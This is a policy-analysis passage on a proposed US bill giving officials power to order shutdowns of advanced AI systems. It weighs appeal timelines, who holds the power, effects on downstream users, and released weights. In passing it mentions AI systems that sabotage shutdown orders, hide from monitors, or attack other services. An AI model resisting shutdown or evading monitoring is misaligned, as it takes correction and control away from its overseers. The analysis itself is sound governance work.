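*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, justifies a federal shutdown power by pointing to the spread of advanced models and agents that can act independently. Such a system could do great damage while lawyers argue over an order, so the Kill Switch Act makes the company obey first and appeal afterwards. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. If the secretary doesn't answer the request within five days, it fails and the system stays off.

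A company could therefore wait a week for its first answer. A mistaken week-long shutdown would cost a company at the revenue threshold almost $10 million, not counting its customers' losses. That is about a tenth of the $100 million in damage that would count as an incident. By the formula for setting a trigger, if the customers' losses were small, a week's shutdown to prevent such damage would be worthwhile once the probability of the damage reached about 10%.

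The bill instead requires the secretary to determine that an incident has already happened. Perez criticises it for reacting to completed incidents instead of imminent harm. That objection is fair for the category covering deaths and damage, but a system that sabotages a shutdown order or hides from its monitor may not have hurt anyone yet, so the secretary could sometimes act on a warning sign.

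Due process need not delay the first order. Perez proposes that each order state its reasons, identify the activity to stop, set conditions for resuming it, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that the order is necessary. An official can write the reasons in a few sentences, and an expiry date doesn't delay the order. The Kill Switch Act provides for review but has no expiry date or conditions for resuming, so a mistaken order could outlast the emergency. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process, which suggests that the two sides in June disagreed more about procedure and evidence than about the principle.

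No government order will be fast enough for failures like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Government powers suit incidents that last for hours or days, and even then officials need to know who should receive the order. In July, they would not have known for days that the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident, and the harm might be over by then. The 24-hour rule in California and New York would serve an emergency power much better.

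### Who should hold the power

If the company controls the switch, as Kennedy proposes, the people who know the system best decide when to use it. But the company also loses the most revenue from a shutdown, so it may require stronger evidence than the public would want. Giving the government the power to order a shutdown addresses that problem, but the power could be misused politically. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. An administration could threaten a shutdown to punish a company that had criticised it, or to extract a concession.

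The bill's safeguards are proportionality, a report to Congress and court review. Its definition of loss of control is too broad, because AI systems often pursue goals that nobody intended. If the invoice agent ran on a covered model and tried to pay as many invoices as possible, genuine or not, it would arguably meet the definition, even though the danger might not extend beyond one company. Limiting the definition to behaviour that threatens serious harm would leave less room for abuse.

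Even if the bill were rejected, the government would still have ways to intervene. It removed Fable 5 from the market with an unpublished export-control order. In the same month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, although only voluntary agreements were in place. A statute with defined triggers, published reasons and a right of appeal could limit political pressure as well as authorise it, if it also restricted these informal routes. The Kill Switch Act does not restrict them.

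Requiring several officials to consent would also protect against misuse, but three officials as reliable as the invented company's reviewers would all agree in only about half of real emergencies. A better arrangement might let one official issue a short order and require the others' consent to extend it. Misuse would then last days instead of months, and one official could act in a real emergency without waiting for the others to agree.

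Spreading the power among agencies that can each act alone, as in Korea, raises a different problem. The American executive order gives AI security tasks to five officials without naming a leader. But Perez warns that a single authority would also have a hard job, because it would have to stay in contact with every company that controls a halting point, put their actions in order and check that each one had worked. One agency could still lead if the law required those companies to agree on a shutdown plan beforehand, as Perez recommends.

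Independent analysts Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They also cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. Public concern is a reason to legislate, but it doesn't settle these questions.

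### Disruption to users

Paul's main objection in the Senate was that AI will soon be everywhere. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" the senator asked, according to A News. The Kill Switch Act would spare most companies that duty, because few would meet its revenue threshold. But a small company's prescription tool may run on a large company's model, and would stop working if the government shut that model down, so the doctor would need a backup.

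To address this, the bill requires the secretary to consider milder measures when writing the rules. The rules might require companies to be able to slow a model, disable one ability, or move a service to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure. These provisions would help only if companies could apply the milder measures in practice, which Anthropic could not do in June.

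### Systems beyond an order's reach

An order to a developer is useful only while the developer controls the system. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can run it on their own servers, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. An article posted by Ted Lieu's office describes American officials debating whether to restrict Chinese models with downloadable weights, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider how companies release their weights when deciding which systems to cover, but gives nobody a way to recall weights once they are released.

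Foreign services present a similar difficulty. The bill allows investigations abroad only where other applicable law permits them. If a service from outside the mainland breaks China's 2023 rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies use technical measures to block it. Blocking protects users inside the country but does not stop the system itself, which may still attack computers elsewhere.

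Perez would extend emergency orders to infrastructure companies, including those that rent out computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools. A government could then halt a foreign or downloaded model running on servers in its territory, even if the developer refused to help. Such orders could also disrupt unrelated customers, so Perez would require them to specify which activity must stop and to limit the effect on everyone else.

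Shutting down servers in another country would still require cooperation. After the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, security companies, domain registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. A participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Governments facing an agent that runs in several countries would be in much the same position, because none of the forty instruments requires the companies behind a shared system to help one another stop it.
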